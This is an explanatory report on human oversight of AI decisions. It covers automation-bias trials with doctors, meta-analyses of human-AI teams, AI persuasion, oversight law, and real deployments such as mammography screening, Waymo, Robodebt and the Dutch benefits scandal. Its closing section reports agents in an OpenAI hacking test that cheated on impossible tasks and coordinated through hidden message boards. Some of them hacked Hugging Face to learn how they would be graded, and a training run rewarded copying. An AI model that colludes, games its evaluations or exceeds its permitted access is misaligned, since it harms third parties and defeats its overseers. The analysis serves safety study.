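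The effect of the payments is better evidence of a bias. The stored advice was the same with and without payments, but people who stood to lose money asked for it less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3) and were right more often. Some of them apparently had doubts that they would otherwise have ignored. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payments on declining, but found no sign of this. Payments made people decline slightly more often whether or not they had AI, and the large gap between people with AI and people without it remained.

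In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as summaries now do in many search engines. Without payment, people declined to answer 1% of the questions when they saw the advice and 35% when they didn't. Nobody has yet tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the advice is usually right. If they do, it may often be harmless, because most of the extra answers would be correct.

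### Planted errors in trials with doctors

Medical decisions differ from film trivia because the person deciding has training and something to lose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

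The doctors who received correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If all the loss came from the three cases with errors, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, although this was optional.

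These doctors had more evidence against the advice than the film participants did, because they had the patient's description and their own training, so it is fair to call what happened automation bias. But the trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether half-wrong advice was worse than none. Nor can we tell how much the course helped, because everyone had taken it. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate randomized trial with 60 doctors who had also had training in AI, those with a language model scored 71.4% and those without one scored 42.6%. The two trials used different cases, but together they suggest that a model can help doctors with AI training a lot when it is right and mislead them when it is wrong.

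Doctors can also underuse a model. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 101 American generalists write treatment plans for cases based on real requests to specialists. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked, in varying order. Specialists had rated how much good or harm thousands of possible actions would do in these cases, so the researchers could score the plans.

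Access to AI improved the doctors' plans, but they still scored below those of several leading models working alone. Conversations with the model averaged fewer than two exchanges, and doctors often left out appropriate actions that it had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions, their plans would have outscored both the ones they actually wrote and the model's. The scoring favours completeness, which raises the scores of models that write long lists and lowers those of doctors who leave obvious steps unwritten. Still, more than 80% of the models' own severe errors were omissions, which a reviewer who checks only whether each recommendation is sound will not notice.

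In other trials too, doctors with AI advice showed no clear advantage over the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did very well by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but they did not clearly outperform the AI.

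### When two heads are worse than one

This pattern is older than the current chatbots. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences in standard deviations so that experiments with different scores could be averaged. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

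The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI did, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, in which the AI was 73% accurate at both. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, and with the AI they reached 69%, which was still below the AI's own score. People alone were 81% accurate at classifying pictures of birds, and with the AI they reached 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the advice.

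Most of those experiments used older types of AI, and almost all the systems left the final decision to a person. Later work has partly confirmed the finding. In October 2026 the original team published *AutoAnalysis*, an analysis of 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. *Confirmation bias* (2025) had noted that the 2022–23 studies in the original collection, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction, which suggested that the loss might be disappearing.

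The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters had tested the AI alone. It is also slightly biased against the combination, which is compared with the higher of two scores. Both scores are partly luck, so the higher one tends to be too high. Mistakes are also possible because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the results agree with the earlier analysis, which people did by hand on almost entirely different studies, so a large mistake is less likely.

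If a hospital's diagnostic program is more accurate than its doctors, these averages suggest that giving doctors the final say will tend to make diagnoses less accurate. But such small experiments are unlikely to include rare disasters, so the averages provide little evidence about them.

### Explanations, warnings and payments

The 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways too. A larger improvement also doesn't show that explanations help people tell good advice from bad, since people could overrely on the AI more, following all its advice more closely, and still do better if most of it is good.

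Experiments with deliberately bad advice are more informative. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

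An explanation helps people tell good advice from bad only if it looks different in the two cases. In the CORA study, doctors saw a supporting citation in 71% of the disagreements in which CORA was right and in 48% of those in which it was wrong. A citation was therefore weak evidence that CORA was right, but the doctors treated it as strong evidence. In the delegation examples, Alice could combine Bob's reason with what she already knew about the boxes. A doctor gains much less from a plausible paragraph that she can't check or doesn't have time to check.

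A warning that appears mainly when the advice is bad should work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in a randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. These doctors' reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than those of the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

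The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The light is probably more useful because it amounts to a second opinion and, unlike the accuracy figure, varied from case to case. It could not catch a mistake that all the models share. The trial did not test this because the planted errors were only in ChatGPT's answers.

Payments for accuracy had a small effect in the film experiments, but the sums were tiny. Larger penalties might work better, though a doctor who fears a lawsuit may find it safer to follow the program than to explain later why she didn't.

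### An adviser that argues back

A reviewer who doubts a recommendation will often ask the system to defend it, so it matters how persuasive language models are and whether people notice when a model's arguments are false.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In most of them, the persuader tried to shift how much someone agreed with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They shifted agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters did not improve significantly after eight hours of coaching with the model that had beaten them.

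The models' advantage seems to come from how much they say. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Persuaders who made more claims persuaded more, and inaccurate claims were correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. People's sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate.

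The models were also more persuasive than professional fundraisers. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus, and a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers. But five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after four and a half months there was no detectable effect on a new donation. This fading makes AI persuasion less worrying for elections a year away, but not for decisions people make within hours of the conversation.

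These models had instructions to persuade, which a medical assistant normally wouldn't have, and none of the participants was supervising an AI system, so the result doesn't show that a reviewer would give in. It does suggest that asking a system for more arguments is a poor way to check it unless the reviewer can verify them. A sycophantic system, one that tends to agree with its user, is also a poor check on the reviewer, because it may defend her mistakes.

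### Losing the skill to check

Oversight also assumes that the person can still do the task. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced a program for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the program in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

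The doctors were experienced, so a fall of six points within months would be alarming if the program caused it. They may have got used to waiting for the program to mark the screen. But the study was observational, and the patients or the workload could have changed over the same period. The program also highlights parts of an image, and the effect on skill might be smaller or larger for someone who discusses a diagnosis with a language model. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined mostly compare performance during a task, not what people can do months later, so they do not settle whether the program caused the fall or whether other kinds of AI would have a similar effect.

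If the effect is real, using the program would weaken a safeguard that hospitals rely on. Regular practice without the program or rotating the doctors who use it might prevent this, but the Polish study tested neither.

### What the law asks of the person in charge

Lawmakers have mostly responded to the uncertainty about AI by requiring that a person be involved in the process. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include programs that assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, watch for malfunctions, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is named in the article.

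None of these duties apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, and has the right to give their own view and contest the decision. The applicant for the car loan would have these rights in Europe.

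The EU rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by adding an employee who clicks "approve". The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

California's legislature went further in 2026 with SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill forbids employers to dismiss or discipline anyone on the basis of an automated system alone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate its output from the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files, work samples and interviews with witnesses, and may not act on the output if this can't be done. The employer must also notify the worker that it used the system, and the worker can ask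 for a description of the data about him.

CDF Labor Law wrote *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) while the bill was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's signature. The firm expected him to sign it, in which case the rules would apply from 1 July 2027. Bloomberg Law reported that he had vetoed an earlier version of the bill in October 2025, calling its rules overly broad.

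### When a reviewer improves the decision

The experiments give a way of judging these rules. Suppose a system is right in a share $a$ of cases. A reviewer corrects a share $r$ of its wrong recommendations, but also replaces a share $f$ of its right ones with something wrong. The accuracy of the two together is

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)\,r$$

This is higher than $a$ only if

$$\frac{r}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

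CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so a reviewer would improve its accuracy only if they were more than seven times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a right one. The doctors in that study corrected 34% of the wrong answers and changed 10% of the right ones to wrong ones, a ratio of a little over three. The ratio must be above 19 if the system is right 95% of the time, and above 99 if it is right 99% of the time. A reviewer who improves a system's accuracy can therefore start to reduce it after an update makes the system better.

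This treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. Suppose an employer's program recommends 1,000 dismissals, of which 950 are justified, and the reviewer is as good as those doctors. She would block about 17 of the 50 unjustified dismissals and about 99 of the justified ones. Accuracy would fall, but her review would still be worthwhile if wrongly dismissing someone is more than about six times as bad as keeping someone the employer had good reason to dismiss. Many people would say it is. SB 947 fits this case well because the reviewer it requires can stop a dismissal but has no duty to look for others to dismiss.

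The California bill would also require the right kind of work. A manager who reads the personnel file and talks to witnesses may learn something the program had no access to, such as that a warehouse worker was slow in March because her scanner was broken. A manager who looks only at the score and its explanation is like the doctors with CORA's citations. Article 22 similarly lets the loan applicant give his own view, which may help because he may know that the bank has confused him with somebody else. But he has to ask to do so, and if he doesn't know why the program refused him, he may not know what to say.

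Article 14 puts more weight on understanding the system and staying aware of automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours on much the same material and still followed planted errors. Overseers probably also need a signal that a particular recommendation is suspect, enough time to look into it, and the authority to reject it. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

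Timing matters most for AI agents. A person can't usefully approve each of several thousand steps, and one who tries will soon approve them without reading. She can review the few that are hard or impossible to undo, such as payments or file deletions, if the agent waits for her before each one.

An employer or hospital can test its reviewers by mixing known errors in with the real recommendations, with a safeguard so that nobody acts on the errors. It can then count how many errors the reviewers catch and how many sound recommendations they overturn. Airports already do something like this when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage to keep screeners alert. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 requires such a measurement, so an organisation could meet the formal requirement for a human reviewer without finding out whether the reviewer catches any errors.

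## What happened where automated systems already decide

Some institutions have measured what happened after they gave an automated system part of a decision, while others found out from the people it had harmed. These records cover many thousands of people over months or years, whereas most of the experiments on doctors involved fewer than a hundred people and a handful of invented cases. Most of the systems are much narrower than a language model, and one did little more than simple division. For each case, it helps to ask what people knew about the system beforehand, who could check or contest its output, how its mistakes were discovered, and which outcomes were measured.

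### Deciding which mammograms need a second reader

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI, a Swedish trial, tested whether software could decide which mammograms need two readers. The program, Transpara, scores each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on the image, but radiologists were told to switch the marks on only at the end of their own reading, a sensible precaution against automation bias. Radiologists made every decision about whom to call back for more tests.

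The hospitals therefore delegated only a small decision, but it could still do harm. If the program gave a low score to a woman with cancer, only one radiologist would have the chance to notice the cancer.

Studies on stored images had suggested that AI programs for reading mammograms find most cancers. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe MASAI as, to their knowledge, the first randomized trial of such a program. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women, after their mammograms, to have the images read with or without the program. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. The researchers checked for harm before they had enrolled everyone. Results for the first 80,033 women showed that radiologists using the program were not finding fewer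 cancers, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

The table gives the final results. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report them as rates in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, and I use "about" to mark rounded figures.

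| | With the program | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using an AI program did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They also often overruled the program. They had instructions to call back women in its highest-risk category unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists called back only 38.9%.

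Interval cancers are the best evidence of what screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with the program, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the program if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they could. The trial is good evidence that the program does no great harm, but it leaves open whether it prevents any interval cancers. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless welcomed the lower rate as a clinically relevant improvement.

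The extra cancers are harder to interpret. Screening with the program found 76 more, but only about 11 fewer turned up later. A computer assigned women to the groups at random, so both should have started with roughly the same number of cancers. Chance may explain some of the remaining 65, but most of the others were presumably tumours that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for at least two years. Finding such a tumour early can save a woman's life, but it can also lead to surgery for one that would never have troubled her.

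The evidence on whether finding the extra cancers helps is mixed. Each group had three lowest-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and often never do. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which tend to grow slowly. It will take a longer follow-up to find out whether fewer women die.

The result also comes from a trial in one part of Sweden, with one program, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Hernström and colleagues cite studies from Sweden and Hungary that used AI differently and found only 4 to 5% more cancers. False alarms did not fall in MASAI, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites a non-randomized study in which they fell by 32%. The program in that study may have been better at avoiding them, or the women in its comparison group may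 have differed in some way.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The software can ask a remote employee about a confusing scene, but nobody approves each turn. Mistakes are fairly hard to hide because a crash usually leaves damage and witnesses. Since 2021, a federal order has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes involving any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer involving a serious injury or death. The published figures imply 3 serious-injury or fatal crashes instead of about 58.

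Most of the dispute is about the 58, because it is an estimate of what human drivers would have done, while the 3 is a count. Waymo reports even minor scrapes, but about a third of injury crashes involving human drivers never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, which tend to have more crashes.

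Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared driverless cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research organisation. They read the companies' descriptions of each incident from mid-2021 to 2024 and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They did not correct for crashes that people fail to report. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

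Journalists were sceptical. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that data on automated cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. This is true, and Teoh and colleagues concede that their coding was subjective. They also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. The small number of crashes is less of a problem overall because the difference is so large, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75% fewer crashes. It is a problem for single cities such as Austin, where Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate on the basis of two crashes.

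The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Much of the gap probably arises because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives extra weight to busy streets, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. The comparison least favourable to Waymo sets its own injury rate, which includes injuries too minor for most people to report, against the lower human rates. Waymo's rate is still 47% lower in San Francisco, 50% lower in Los Angeles, 58% lower in Phoenix and 63% lower in Austin. This is only a rough check because the years differ, but it suggests that Waymo does have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers, though by an uncertain margin.

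Nearly half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo finds 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, but a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take one would want a comparison with drivers like her.

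The record also covers a limited range of roads and weather. Both comparisons leave out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts also note that the cars are restricted to urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough to produce a statistically clear result, as one would expect from the RAND calculation.

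Waymo's record also does not cover its competitors. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped running driverless cars that month. Outsiders could not calculate a comparable crash rate for Cruise because companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo published enough mileage data.

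### Predicting cost instead of need

A system can also have an excellent record at the wrong task. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from specially trained nurses. The program was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the cost of each patient's care over the next year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

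They usually do, but American health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Suppose that a patient has $n$ chronic illnesses, that the health system spends $s$ dollars a year on each, and that the program offers extra help to anyone whose predicted cost is at least $C$. Then a patient qualifies if

$$n \ge \frac{C}{s}$$

If $C$ is $12,000 and $s$ is $3,000 for white patients but $2,400 for Black patients, a white patient qualifies with four illnesses and a Black patient needs five. This can happen even if the program does not use race, and the one in the study did not. Better predictions would not help, because a program that predicted every patient's cost to the dollar would still produce this bias.

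The real figures were close to those in this invented example. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing equally sick patients of both races would have raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the developer to make the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%.

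The program predicted costs about equally well for both races, so testing only its cost predictions would have revealed no problem. The researchers discovered the bias because they had both the program's scores and medical records showing how sick the patients were. Patients whom the program passed over were unlikely to complain, since they probably never knew they had been considered.

### Robodebt

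Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule that was easy to understand. Welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only what an employer had paid over a year. From 2015, the system spread those earnings evenly over the period, dividing a full year's pay by 26, and compared the average with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher and the person did not produce evidence such as old payslips, the system calculated a debt.

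The rule works for someone with a steady wage. But a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she is earning nothing. The system spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, so it counts A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she claimed. If she received a hypothetical benefit of A$500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system would calculate that she was entitled to only A$50. Over 13 fortnights, it would bill her for A$5,850 that she does not owe.

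Officials had previously treated a mismatch with tax records as a reason to investigate. The new system required recipients to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with years-old payslips from an employer that no longer existed. This saved the government enough work to increase such reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The government had good reason to know that the method was wrong. A royal commission reported in 2023 that departmental lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with the law. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, though an appeal might have led to a public ruling that applied to everyone, and it kept sending out the letters. It did not concede the point until November 2019, when a case brought by a recipient,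 Deanna Amato, reached the Federal Court. By then it had used averaging to claim at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million.

Interpretability research would not have helped here, because the flaw was simple enough for a bright schoolchild to find. Recipients, journalists and lawyers did find it, but they had no power to stop the scheme, and those who had that power didn't use it. The amount of money collected was also a very poor measure of success, because every false debt that somebody paid made the scheme look better. If the government had checked a few hundred randomly chosen debts against payslips before sending any more letters, it would probably have exposed the problem within weeks.

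### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a program to choose which applications its staff should check. The program had learned from examples of applications officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score. For some years the program also took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority later found this unlawful and discriminatory. According to *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 report by Amnesty International, the officials who checked the high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores.

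The tax authority applied the law in an all-or-nothing way, so a check could ruin an honest applicant. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000 a year, and the state pays €9,000 and she pays €1,000. If she can prove that she paid only €700 of her share, a proportionate response might be to recalculate the allowance as 90% of €9,700 and ask for €270 back. The tax authority often demanded the whole €9,000. It also ruled that many parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

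This was only partly a scandal about an algorithm, although people often describe it as one. The families whose case did most to expose it came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childminding agency. The program unfairly brought other parents under scrutiny, but officials and courts were responsible for what happened to them next. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

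The parents' lawyer, the national ombudsman, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws gradually uncovered what had happened. The government resigned in January 2021, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, some of whom had lost their homes.

The officials who used the Dutch program could not see how it worked, but the Australian rule was simple, so a lack of understanding does not explain why both went wrong. In both countries, the agency assumed that a mismatch or missing document meant the person owed money, and left that person to prove otherwise. Appeals in both countries also failed for years to stop the practice. A right to contest the decision would help the man who was refused a car loan only if somebody with the power to change the result looked at his evidence.

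### Language models in clinics, offices and courts

Institutions have used language models for a much shorter time, and few have measured the outcomes. One of the best studies, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. The study describes a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. The tool showed a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians had to look at the red ones but made the final decision.

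The study covered 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. These results are encouraging because they come from real patients. But the reviewers relied on the clinicians' notes, which the tool prompted clinicians to write more fully, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. The study found no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. OpenAI helped to run the study, so independent replication would be valuable.

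The measurements are weaker in public administration. In late 2024, about 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built on language models. By their own estimates, it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of Copilot and did not find robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive.

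Most of the evidence from the courts is a list of failures. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of cases in which courts found that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of judgments that do not exist. It had hundreds of entries by the end of 2025. The database shows that the problem is common enough to matter, but it can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with a language model or how many false citations judges missed. The number of entries could rise because the models are getting worse, because more lawyers are using them or because judges are checking more carefully.

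### Why a narrow record does not cover a general system

The Swedish and Waymo results are not evidence that AI in general is ready for such decisions. Transpara receives only one kind of image and produces a risk score, and within about two years doctors usually know whether the woman had a noticeable cancer. Waymo's cars do a more varied job, but crashes are easy to identify, and the company chooses which streets the cars drive on.

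The clinics in Nairobi, by contrast, could use the language model behind their tool to write letters to patients or choose a dose without installing anything new, but the results for spotting errors in notes would be weak evidence of how well it does either task. Even for spotting errors, the study provides little evidence about rare conditions. A condition that accounts for one visit in 2,000 would have come up about 20 times in the whole study, and only some of those patients would have seen a clinician who had the tool.

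Good records also take time. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. That result is for version 1.7 of Transpara, and newer versions of such software can behave differently. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography program and found that the newer one gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers detected by screening, and the older one to 87.1%. The two versions did equally well on interval cancers. Hospitals can run a comparison like this on stored mammograms whenever the software changes, because they already know which women had cancer. Nobody has a comparable archive of questions and known outcomes for most of what people ask a language model.

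## Incidents with AI agents, and when developers held back

There is no archive of known outcomes for AI agents either. Much of the public evidence about what they do when nobody approves each step comes from reports that developers and testers wrote after something went wrong. These reports can prove that a behavior occurs, and sometimes explain why, but they are poor evidence of how often it occurs.

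### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Under the instructions, an agent that got the data any other way would fail. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. It also set up the tests to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with each other.

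Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw gave no access to the data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some assigned work to others, and some ruined their own chances at a task to get information for the group. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and copied private data and code.

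The agents had very little to gain from attacking Hugging Face. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they believed that a scoring program would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, and METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so any of the agents could have handed in the data and received full marks.

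OpenAI gives a different motive, saying that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Storing the solutions more securely would remove that motive if OpenAI is right, but would do little if the agents were trying to find out how they would be graded.

The agents' chains of thought show that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined in anyway because they thought it would be useful and because they tended to help their "peers". A supervisor who read this reasoning at the time would have had good grounds to stop them. OpenAI sells a tool in which a second model reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, but it had not used the tool on these tests. OpenAI later found that the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it checked.

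### How long it went unnoticed

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the intruder had taken any of its data. On 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved, and only because it had investigated an alert about their activity inside its own network.

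OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In May, agents in training had begun leaving each other notes, and an OpenAI team saw one agent do this and others reach the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded a shared system, and OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the system and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the new message board appeared the next day.

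Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. So some people at the company had the relevant facts, but those who could have stopped the tests for good did not. The lawyers who advised against Robodebt were in a similar position, except that their superiors had been told.

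### What the investigators could establish about the cause

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. The evidence that impossible tasks contributed is fairly strong. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them work longer.

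OpenAI traces the habit to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the training software rewarded the result, which reinforced the cheating. OpenAI also reviewed the records of one training run that contributed to the research model, and found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often as the run went on. Training is a plausible cause, but the evidence is a trend that OpenAI picked out afterwards, when it already knew what to look for. A stronger test would be to train the same model without rewards for cheating and see whether it still behaved this way.

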